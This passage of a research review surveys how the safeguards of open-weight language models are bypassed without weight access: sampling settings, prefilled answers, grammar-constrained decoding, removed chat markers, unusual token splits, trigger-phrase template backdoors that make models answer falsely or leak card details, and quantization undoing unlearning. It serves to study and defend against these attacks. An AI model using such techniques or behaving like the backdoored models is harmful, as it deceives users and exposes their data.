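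*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found the same pattern with 876 harmful prompts, four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts under different combinations. Verdicts varied most for requests for copyrighted text, at least on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the changes came from the automatic judge or small hardware rounding differences, because 5% to 12% of prompts changed verdict even under greedy decoding.

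A higher temperature doesn't reliably produce more harm. Larsen measured the lowest compliance rate at temperature 1, the highest tested, possibly because the answers had become less coherent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at a range of temperatures. On one test, 3% to 4% of answers were unsafe at temperatures up to 1, and 8.3% were unsafe at 1.3. At 1.6, the model produced degenerate text. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, may be more sensitive to temperature. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that the safety score of a small DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, while top-p and top-k made little difference.

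An attack can be more effective if it changes two settings together. At temperature 2 with the default cut-off, Llama 3.1 8B wrote almost only gibberish, so Howard and colleagues used a stricter cut-off that kept the text readable. Someone who tested only the temperature would have concluded that high values just make the output unreadable.

### Why a prefilled opening works

Safety training can make a harmful answer unlikely without doing much to most of that answer. The probability of a harmful answer is

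P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening),

where the last term is the probability of the rest once the opening is in place. If the opening has a probability of 12% and the rest 90%, the whole answer has about 11%. Prefilling makes the opening certain, so the probability jumps to 90%. If training had instead lowered the second factor, prefilling would gain the attacker little.

Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mostly lowered the probability of a harmful answer's first few tokens. They took harmful answers and compared, one token at a time, the probabilities from models before and after safety training. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p / q), which is zero when two distributions agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They also tested a Llama 2 model with no safety training. When they prefilled its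 answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers don't write refusals that begin halfway through harmful instructions. In reinforcement learning, a model gets rewards or penalties for its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings it would need to practise recovering from.

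A prefilled model still represents the request as harmful. It processes the request before the prefilled words, so those words can't change its activations on the request. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) trained a simple classifier on these activations and found that it rated the requests a model went on to answer as no less harmful than those it refused. When Kwon stopped the early part of the answer from drawing on the prefilled words, harmful continuations became much rarer, and the same happened in a model without safety training. This suggests that prefilling works mainly because language models continue whatever text they have, rather than because it switches off a safety mechanism. Most of the experiments used models with under 4 billion parameters. In two larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the same short prefilled opening cut refusals from nearly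 100% to 24% and 15%, respectively.

### Training past the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this weakness by training a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They used 256 such examples, with up to 100 harmful tokens before the refusal, and mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. Prefilling five tokens produced harmful answers to 42.1% of requests with the original Llama 2 7B and 2.8% with the retrained model. The success rate of the attack that varies sampling settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%, although the training hadn't targeted that attack. The retrained model was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

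An attacker can respond with a longer opening. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled models' answers with up to thousands of tokens of harmful text. With 25 tokens, the refusal rate of ordinary models, including gpt-oss, fell from about 100% to under 10%. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method still refused 47% to 61% of the time, while the standard version almost never did. That is a real improvement, but an attacker who already has 500 tokens of a harmful answer may need less help from the model.

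With a reasoning model, an attacker can prefill the reasoning as well as the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a defence that starts some training examples with up to 500 words of deliberately bad reasoning, so that the model learns to recover from it.

### Prefilling on recent models

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) ran the largest test so far, comparing 23 kinds of opening, with five variants of each, across 50 model set-ups. The 179 requests were plainly harmful and mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful only if two automatic judges both rated the answer substantially helpful. For a fair comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefilling.

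For most of the large recent models, the most effective kind of prefilled opening succeeded on 74% to over 90% of requests. Trying all 23 kinds brought success close to 100% for nearly every model, and to 75% for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. Prefilling accounts for only part of DeepSeek-R1's result, since the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests without it.

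The choice of opening made a large difference. A generic agreement to help worked on 19.6% of requests on average, one that named the topic worked on 47.1%, and the best kind reached 73.7%. The choice of opening may partly explain why prefilling looked weak against the 8-billion-parameter SEAM and TAR models in the last section, although the models and requests also differed.

When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, even the full set of openings succeeded on only 25% of requests. When they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, the full set succeeded on at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 points with almost every opening. A utility constraint that allowed a 10% loss on this test would have excluded nearly all of these attacks. But it would have allowed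 an opening written specifically for this model, which lowered the score by only 4.8 points and succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

Several of these successes are not clear-cut, because some models often wrote the harmful text in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count this as a success, which is reasonable because an attacker running the model at home can read everything it writes. They did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct.

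### Answers forced into code

A forced output format can remove refusals by accident. Programmers use grammars to make sure that a model's code will run. At each step the software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero and rescales the rest:

P_G(token) = P(token) / Σ P(permitted tokens), for permitted tokens only.

When a decoder allows only valid Python, a refusal in plain English has zero probability. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) asked ten models for malicious programs while an ordinary Python grammar constrained their output. The average attack success rate rose from 55% to 82% on five models they ran themselves, and from 22% to 67% on five they reached through paid services. On one of the two sets of requests, the rate for the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 20%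 to 86%.

These rates count any answer a judge model found harmful. A stricter measure counts only code that did what the request asked. By that measure, MiniMax-M2.7 went from 17% to 64% and gpt-oss-120b only from 14% to 32%. On the other set, Llama 3 8B produced working malicious code less often with the grammar than without it.

Further training on ordinary refusals lowered the attack's average success against Qwen2.5-Coder-7B only from 83% to 77%. Zhang, Lu and Li also trained the model to write harmless, unrelated code whenever a refusal was impossible, and success fell to 6%. So a developer can build resistance to this decoding rule into the weights, but only if they anticipate the rule.

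### Safeguards that are themselves decoding rules

Companies that host models can use the same tools defensively. Refusal-gated decoding, which Howard and colleagues propose, checks whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding and samples at a high temperature only if it wouldn't. *Any-Depth Alignment* interrupts a long answer, inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and stops if the model now refuses. This raised the refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, from under 25% to over 95% on heavily prefilled answers. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes in the scores of a safer model. An attacker can instead mix in the scores of a model that complies.

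Some text watermarks work this way too. In a common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select half of the vocabulary, then slightly raises the scores of that half. In ordinary text, about 100 of every 200 tokens come from the favoured half. A 200-token text with 140 would be nearly six standard deviations above that, so anyone with the key could be fairly sure the model wrote it. The watermark is meant to make misuse traceable, but the model's output carries it only if the decoding rule is running when the text is generated.

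Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out all of these. Casper and colleagues review only safeguards that users of an open-weight model can't trivially disable, which excludes a watermark in the decoding rule. A developer who wants the watermark to survive has to train it into the weights, and an attacker can still try to remove it by fine-tuning.

### Ordinary settings with unusual effects

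There is a fair case against calling any of this tampering. Temperature and top-p are settings that every user is expected to adjust, and few people would call a novelist who raises the temperature a tamperer. Paid services also offer several of the stronger options. OpenAI and Fireworks AI let customers supply a grammar, and Struppek and colleagues note that several providers support prefilling. If tampering means only what requires access to the weights, these changes don't count, and publishing the weights adds little to the danger.

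That last step is weaker than it looks, because a company that offers prefilling can still filter the answers or withdraw the feature, whereas someone running the model at home can use every option in any combination.

A better reason to test these changes is that setting a new temperature or prefilling a sentence takes almost no effort or compute. Once A includes such changes, they count towards the worst case H_A(b) even when the budget b is too small for a single step of fine-tuning. A developer who reports that a model withstands 500 training steps, but measures refusals only at the default settings and with no prefilled text, has tested the safeguard under just one of the many combinations of settings and prefills that any user can easily choose.

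Prefilling and forced formats deserve more testing effort than temperature and cut-offs because they did far more damage. Temperature and cut-offs had modest and uneven effects on recent models, so testing a few settings with repeated sampling would probably reveal most of the danger. Prefilling and forced formats matter most for safeguards that rely on the model refusing to answer rather than lacking the knowledge.

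## Do tokenizer and chat template edits count as tampering?

Prefilling adds words after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Someone running a model on their own machine can also edit the markers or change how the tokenizer splits the text between them. Neither edit changes the weights, and none of the research definitions of tampering compared earlier mentions either one.

A user may make such an edit so that their own copy refuses less, while a distributor may make one to harm whoever downloads the file. A check that protects downloaders from a dishonest distributor won't stop users from editing their own copies, because they can choose to skip it.

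### How messages become one sequence

Suppose a system message asks for one-word answers, and a user asks which bird lays the largest egg. Write s and q for the two messages, b for the marker that begins a turn and e for the marker that ends one. A typical chat template joins them into

b + system + s + e + b + user + q + e + b + assistant

and the model continues with "Ostrich" and an end marker of its own. The tokenizer has a reserved number for each marker and cuts everything else into ordinary pieces of words. Developers usually apply the same layout during safety training, so the model has practised refusing mostly inside it.

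If the user deletes the markers and role names, only s and q remain, and the model may well add another question about birds instead of answering. If someone edits the tokenizer so that it no longer recognises the marker e, the tokenizer splits it into punctuation and letters. The model then receives the numbers for those pieces instead of the one number it learned to treat as that marker.

The same word can also be split into different tokens. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer normally splits into "p" and "enguin", although its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". The model looks up different embeddings for the two splits.

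Some tokenizer edits are exactly equivalent to weight edits, because the model uses an input token's number only to look up its embedding. If someone swaps the numbers of "ostrich" and "penguin" in the tokenizer, the model reads each word as the other. Swapping the two words' rows in the embedding table has the same effect on what the model reads. Under the weights-only definition by Tamirisa and colleagues, the row swap is tampering but the tokenizer edit is not.

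### Removing the role markers

*ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sent 520 harmful instructions to eight models, four of them open-weight, and changed the format around the instructions. One test removed all the markers and role names. Another replaced the model's own template with ChatML, an OpenAI format. The table shows the percentage of answers that a separate judge model rated harmful.

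| Model | Own template | No markers | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.2 |

Removing the markers weakened refusals in all four models. Switching to ChatML weakened them much less, except in Vicuna, and made Mistral safer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that refusals learned with one template largely carry over to another. If so, a model needs some recognisable conversation format to refuse reliably, but not necessarily the one it was trained on.

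Without markers, 90.6% of Vicuna's answers contained no standard refusal phrase, more than twice the share that the judge found harmful. A test based only on refusal phrases would therefore have exaggerated the danger.

Removing the markers also made ordinary jailbreak prompts more effective. The success rate of one automated method for writing such prompts rose from 7.3% of requests to Llama 2 with the normal template to 83.3% without the markers. Jiang and colleagues also tested prefilling, which they treat as a second way of breaking the template's rules.

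These models are old, and a current model may react differently. The edit requires control over the chat template but not access to the weights. It worked on GPT-3.5, a closed model, where the rate rose from 6.3% to 76.9%. Jiang and colleagues couldn't try it on Gemini or Claude because the interfaces for those models always applied the template. No company can enforce the template on an open-weight model.

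A developer can train a model to resist chat template edits. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna on examples with altered formats, and after 20 passes through the data, the model gave no harmful answers when the markers were removed or the format was switched to ChatML. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.28 to 6.02, which they call a significant loss, though some developers would probably accept it. After only five passes, the model still gave harmful answers to 33.3% of requests in ChatML. The test used the same kinds of alteration as the training, so it doesn't show how the model would handle other kinds.

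The format can affect whether a model shows what it knows, as well as whether it refuses. For example, the first TAR model scored higher on hazardous biology after testers switched to the chat format.

### Same text, different tokens

A word of n letters can be split in 2^(n−1) ways, or 64 for "penguin". Only the splits whose pieces are all in the vocabulary are usable, but the number of usable splits still grows exponentially with the length of the text. Models train almost entirely on the one split the tokenizer normally produces.

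Geh and colleagues first tested whether models understand the other splits. On a small set of 15 multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell gradually as the splits became less like the normal one, so a moderately unusual split keeps most of the meaning. Refusals were more fragile. The team searched for splits of harmful requests that made a compliant answer more likely, without changing the text. On one collection of requests, the StrongREJECT score rose from 0.02 for all three models to 0.28 for Llama 3, 0.15 for Gemma 2 and 0.21 for OLMo 2.

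Those scores are moderate, but altered token splits were more dangerous in some combinations. On OLMo 2, an existing jailbreak method scored 0.24 alone and 0.67 with altered splits. On Llama 3, the same combination scored only 0.10, lower than altered splits alone.

Unusual splits can also bring back facts that a developer has tried to remove. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that locate the weights responsible for a fact and change them so that the model gives a different answer or none. They applied these methods to five models with 8 to 13 billion parameters and asked about each fact using 30 random alternative splits. On average, 38.6% of the splits produced the original answer.

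Some alternative splits fail to produce the right answer even in an unedited model, so 38.6% understates how much of the fact survives. In one test on Llama 3, 70.1% of the alternative splits gave the original answer before the edit and 43.8% gave it afterwards, so by this measure the edit suppressed less than half of what it was supposed to remove.

An attacker who doesn't know the original answer can still find it. Baser and colleagues chose splits whose activations were neither too close to those of the normal split nor too far from them, discarded the answers that matched the edited one, and took the most common of the rest. The original answer was the most common for 60.9% of the facts and among the five most common for 74.5%.

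The facts were harmless, such as details about real authors. The six methods make small, targeted changes. Baser and colleagues left out unlearning by fine-tuning, which is closer to what TAR and SEAM do. In a side experiment, fine-tuning suppressed the alternative splits better but did about five times as much damage to related facts. So the result is a good reason to test unlearned models with several splits, but it isn't evidence that such a test would break TAR.

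A user running an open-weight model can feed it unusual splits without editing any file, by supplying the token IDs directly. Users of a hosted service that accepts only text can't do this, because the service splits the text itself. If tampering means anything that requires control of the model, choosing the splits fits that definition better than prefilling, which several paid services offer.

### A template that waits for a phrase

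Because a chat template is a program, it can contain conditions, and Fogel and colleagues study a distributor who uses one to plant a backdoor. They write a release as a pair M = (θ, T), where θ stands for the weights and T for the template. The distributor publishes M′ = (θ, T′), with the same weights and a new template:

- T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase
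- T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Here m is the conversation and π is a hidden instruction. T′ puts π at the start of the input, before the system prompt. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds of lines. The distributor picks a trigger phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway, such as a polite request for precision. The distributor then needs no further contact with them.

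Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the clean or altered template and with or without the trigger phrase. The hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers. With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. When either was missing, it changed by less than two points on average, as expected, because without the trigger the altered template gives the model exactly the same input as the clean one.

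The wrong answers were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model normally answered "a priest", but with the trigger it answered "a doctor".

Larger models were usually easier to misuse in this way. Accuracy fell to 19% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.2% for the 70-billion-parameter one. This is probably because larger models follow instructions more faithfully, including hidden ones, although Fogel and colleagues say they haven't established the cause. Qwen3-4B was an exception, and its accuracy stayed at 68%.

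With a different hidden instruction, the models added a link chosen by the attacker. On average, they included it visibly in about 90% of triggered answers, hid it in a comment in 81%, and wrote it in encoded form in 67%. They never included it without the trigger. The choice of inference engine, the program that loads and runs a model, made little difference either. When Fogel and colleagues repeated the experiments on three models with four engines, triggered accuracy on the factual questions stayed between 2% and 10%.

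The consequences are worse when a model can take actions. In one demonstration, an altered model controlled a web browser and bought two items from a mock shop. In all four triggered trials, it sent the fake card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. In another demonstration, a coding assistant added a malicious script to a web application when the user asked it to prepare the application for release.

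Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 trials on two benchmarks for agents, where the results varied more. On one benchmark, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered trials with a Mistral model, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The benchmarks' defences mostly failed because they guard against instructions hidden in documents and tool results, while this attack puts its instruction in the system prompt. On the other benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate with the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

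### Why nobody noticed the altered files

The attack suits the way people share models. Fogel and colleagues estimate that GGUF files make up 89.5% of the quantized releases on Hugging Face. They uploaded several altered files there, and the platform's scans didn't flag them. The scans check for malware and for files that run unsafe code when opened, but the altered template only adds text to the model's input.

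Fogel and colleagues removed the files and reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models at home, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack. The altered templates add an instruction to give a fixed label to any text containing a trigger, such as calling every such film review positive. With a single trigger word, Llama 3.1 70B gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of film reviews, but only to 35.6% of product reviews, where it had six labels to choose from. Some of the lower rates show no effect. For example, Phi-3.5's rate of 47% on film reviews is what an unaltered model would achieve, because half the reviews already had the attacker's label.

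Hugging Face's scans missed these templates as well. Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o about each of 40 altered templates five times, and it flagged only five of the templates in any of its answers. A newer model might do better. Fogel and colleagues think a scanner could look for templates that both check the user's words and add a system instruction. Such a scanner would have caught their two main examples, but they concede that an attacker who expects it can disguise the pattern.

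### A planted token

Tokenizers carry a similar risk when developers combine models. To give one model another's vocabulary, a developer can use a tool that performs a tokenizer transplant. The model that supplies the new tokens is the donor, and the one that receives them is the base. The base has no embedding for a token that only the donor knows, so the tool has to construct one. It finds coefficients β that express the donor's embedding in terms of tokens both models share, then reuses them in the base:

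x_donor ≈ Σ β_j d_j, and then x_base = Σ β_j b_j

where d_j and b_j are the two models' embeddings of shared token j.

In *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can exploit the reuse of coefficients. In an invented example, two shared tokens have nearly the same embedding in the donor, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), but very different ones in the base, (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attacker adds a donor token with the embedding (0, −0.5). In the donor, only the coefficients 5 and −5 produce that embedding. In the base, the same coefficients give (5, −5), a vector about 14 times as long. In real models, the attacker chooses the new embedding so that the donor almost never generates the token but the base generates it constantly.

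Liu and colleagues built such tokens for 65 pairs of models. They could adapt one small Gemma model to attack 13 base models by changing only the added embedding. Merging the result with a clean model didn't remove the token, and fine-tuning with adapters suppressed it mainly on prompts similar to the training data. The damage they describe is mostly to reliability and reputation, for example when a company's chatbot keeps printing an offensive word. The attacker adds a row to the donor's embedding table, so this is a weight edit as well as a tokenizer edit, but the harm occurs in a model whose weights the attacker never touched.

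### What checksums and signatures can detect

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. If a developer publishes checksums only for the weight files, a downloader can use them to confirm that the weights are genuine, but not to detect whether someone has replaced a separate template or tokenizer file.

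A GGUF file contains both the chat template and the weights, so changing either one changes the file's checksum. But comparing that checksum with the developer's doesn't help, because lowering the precision also changes the weights, so even an honest volunteer's reduced-precision copy doesn't match.

Fogel and colleagues wrote a tool that extracts the chat templates from two GGUF files, compares their checksums and shows any lines that differ. It would reveal their own attack to anyone who has a trustworthy copy of the original template. But many companies edit templates for good reasons, such as adding their own system prompt, and the tool would flag those edits too, so someone would have to read each difference.

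A digital signature adds proof of who published a file. The publisher signs the file's checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends signatures along with other standard software security practices, such as listing a release's components and making builds reproducible. The table compares a checksum of the developer's weight files with a developer's signature on every file in the release.

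| What happened | Checksum of the weights | Signature on the whole release |
|---|---|---|
| A distributor replaced a separate template file | Matches | Fails |
| A distributor lowered the precision and replaced the template | Doesn't match, but neither does an honest copy | Missing, as it is from an honest copy |
| A developer transplanted tokens from a malicious donor | Matches for the base before the transplant | Valid for the base before the transplant |
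| The original developer hid a behaviour in the weights | Matches | Valid |
| A user removed the markers at home | Matches | Fails if the user edited a file, but the user needn't check |

The second row probably matters most in practice because volunteers' GGUF files are so common. Volunteers could sign their files, which would at least stop others from altering them under the same name. A signed record of the original weights, conversion settings and template would be more useful, because others could then repeat the conversion and compare the results.

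A valid signature proves only where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) makes this point about behaviour trained into the weights. Safe file formats and scanners can stop a file from running code when it loads, but they can't detect harmful behaviour that appears only in certain situations. A distributor can also sign a malicious template, in which case the signature would help identify the culprit if the name behind the key is real.

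### Templates that carry safety rules

A template's position makes it useful for safety as well as for attacks. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that remove fake role markers from the user's message and label the message as untrusted. They tested one model from each of the seven families, with 100 jailbreak prompts per model. The models as released refused an average of 61% of the prompts. This rose to 69% with the safety template, and to 73% with both the template and a safety-oriented system prompt. The models refused almost no harmless questions. The gains varied, and Llama 3.1 refused fewer jailbreak prompts with both changes (63%) than with the system prompt alone (73%).

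Someone can strengthen a tokenizer in a similar way. If a web page contains the text of a marker, the tokenizer may convert it into the marker's reserved number, and the model then treats part of the page as a new turn in the conversation. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) found that all 256 widely downloaded tokenizers it examined allowed this. It proposes a tokenizer in which no text can produce a marker's number and only the template can insert one.

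Their edit helped most against forged tool results, whose success rate fell from 33.1% to 7.4%, though one model accounted for almost all of that drop. Forged user turns still succeeded 92.8% of the time, down from 99.9%, when the system message included nothing about untrusted text. Forged system messages succeeded more often, rising from 46.9% to 68.0%. Yang and colleagues conclude that text that only looks like a marker can strongly influence a model.

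These measures protect a deployed model from its users and from the documents it reads, but whoever runs the model can delete them. A refusal rate measured with a safety template therefore describes the pair (θ, T), while an attacker running the model can use θ with any template or none. Llama 2's refusals depended on its system prompt in the same way. If a developer claims that the weights themselves resist misuse, the tests should include runs without the safety text, without role markers, and with some alternative ways of splitting the text into tokens. Like changes to decoding settings, these changes take so little effort that they belong in A even when the attacker's budget is tiny.

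Training a model to resist a malicious distributor's template makes less sense. The hidden instruction reaches the model in the same form as an honest company's system prompt, and a model that ignored both would be of little use to the company. Replacing the template is tampering with the release, but downloaders need a way to verify the whole package, which safety training can't provide.

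## Do quantization, pruning and merging count when no harm is meant?

Volunteers who quantize a model for a GGUF file usually want it to fit on a smaller machine. Other people prune a model, which means setting some of its weights to zero, or merge it with another model to combine their skills. All three operations modify the weights directly, so the definition of tampering by Tamirisa and colleagues covers them regardless of intent. Because these operations are routine, people often run a model that differs from the one the developer tested.

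### Rounding to a grid

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid. Suppose the grid has a step of 0.1 and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.12 to 0.09. Quantization rounds this weight to 0.1. It would have rounded the original 0.12 to 0.1 too, so the unlearning is lost for this weight.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the rule as

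Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and the maximum runs over a group of weights that share one grid. If the largest weight in the group is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. An update smaller than the step tends to vanish, so a 4-bit grid, which is 16 times as coarse, erases far more than an 8-bit one.

Some small updates survive rounding because the weight lies near a boundary. With a step of 0.1, the boundary between 0.1 and 0.2 is at 0.15. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.16 to 0.13, rounding turns that change of 0.03 into a drop from 0.2 to 0.1. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, 30% of updates of this size cross one, and each crossing moves the weight by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.03. Rounding therefore replaces many small changes with fewer, larger ones. Unlearning could plausibly fail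 as a result, but only a test can show whether it does.

### Unlearned text that comes back

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. They used two basic unlearning methods. Gradient ascent (GA) trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as examples of bad answers. They ran each method alone and also while protecting related knowledge that the model should keep, either by continuing to train on that knowledge or by penalizing departures from the original model's predictions.

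The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the real text of the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| GA with continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| GA with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
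| NPO with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Almost nothing changed at 8 bits, but at 4 bits most of the text came back in three of the four unlearned models. Zhang and colleagues reported that unlearning methods that protect other knowledge left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The model trained without the novels didn't improve when rounded, so the text must have come from what the unlearned models still held. AWQ and GPTQ, two more elaborate 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce the rounding error, gave almost the same results on the news articles.

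The paper lists two full-precision scores for some methods, such as 13.0 and 23.8 for GA with the penalty. The rise to 75.6 is large from either starting point.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the updates. Unlearning benchmarks typically use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, against 0.0003 for the original training of Llama 3 8B, because larger updates damage the rest of the model. The results for NPO without any protection fit this explanation. In full precision, that model had lost both the novels and everything it was supposed to keep. Rounding it to 4 bits raised its score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep from 0 to 17.8, so the rounding had undone some of the damage along with some of the unlearning.

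Not every method fails this way. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compares several on the same benchmark. All four measures of remembered text rose at 4 bits with NPO and the penalty, one of them from 0 to 49, but all four fell with RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on unwanted material much as the first stage of TAR does. These tests use news and novels, so they are a reason to check models that have unlearned hazardous biology, but they don't show that those models would fail.

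### Unlearning that survives rounding

Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, is meant to make the updates larger than the grid step. It uses a higher learning rate but changes only the parts of the model most involved in producing the unwanted text. For GA with the penalty, SURE cut the 4-bit score on the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, close to the score of the model trained without them. It also cut the 4-bit score on the knowledge worth keeping from 51.3 to 35.5. With another combination, the model's score on a test of general facts fell from 6.7 to 0. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

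Later methods try to give the same protection with fewer drawbacks. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates larger updates in selected layers so that more of them cross a rounding boundary. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights where small shifts in any direction make little difference to what the model has forgotten, so that rounding has less effect even without larger updates. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale* also held up fairly well at 4 bits, with none of its four scores rising by more than 9.4 points.

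*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) does the unlearning with an adapter, but the adapter's own weights can also be quantized. *DurableUn* (2026) simulates 4-bit rounding of those weights for seven unlearning methods, and the method that forgot best was also the most fragile. Quantization had a different effect when the adapter was merged into the model first, so a developer who tests only one order of operations can't assume the result holds for the other.

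Coarse quantization can also weaken an attack. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025), two models had their weights altered to make them comply with harmful requests. They fulfilled 84.9% and 86.8% of these requests before quantization, and 39.6% and 62.3% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference.

### What ordinary quantization does to refusals

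Refusal training usually changes a model more than unlearning does, so there is less reason to expect rounding to remove its effects. Some of the reported damage is still alarming. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested four quantization methods on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B and concluded that all of them weaken safety. The original Llama 2 fulfilled 0.3% of harmful requests, and the 4-bit AWQ version fulfilled 42.4%.

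Those two numbers aren't comparable. Chen and colleagues measured the 42.4% while varying the sampling settings, an attack that raised the rate to 29.8% even in the unquantized model. Quantization therefore added about 13 points rather than 42. Their other three methods include some fine-tuning, and with ten harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, the rates for 4-bit Llama 2 reached 71% to 85%. With ten harmless examples, the rates were still between 17% and 42%, but harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself, so these figures don't isolate the effect of rounding.

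*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to 7 billion parameters. GGUF formats from Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit type, up to 8 bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while general text quality held steady or improved, so a volunteer who checked only text quality before publishing them would have missed the drop.

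Part of the disagreement between studies comes from how they count refusals. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found that a standard keyword detector missed many refusals from one model family because the models' output used curly apostrophes and the keyword list used straight ones. Across eight models of under 2 billion parameters, a corrected detector recorded 4.7 points fewer refusals at 4 bits. After calibrating against human labels, Abbas and colleagues measured a rise in harmful compliance of only 2.6 points. They also cite a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal, which found that 4-bit quantization made little difference for most models and that temperature mattered more.

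A broken model can also look like a dangerous one. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that reducing Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of its answers had become repetitive nonsense, and its score on a programming test had dropped from 41% to 9%. Any reasonable utility constraint would exclude that model. The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent, and its rate rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, or 13 more requests out of 300. Quantizing it with AWQ instead lowered the rate to 11.0%.

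### Why two 4-bit copies can behave differently

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) offers the best explanation so far for such mixed results. Kaya quantized three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to 4 bits. With the first eight tokens of a compliant answer prefilled, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

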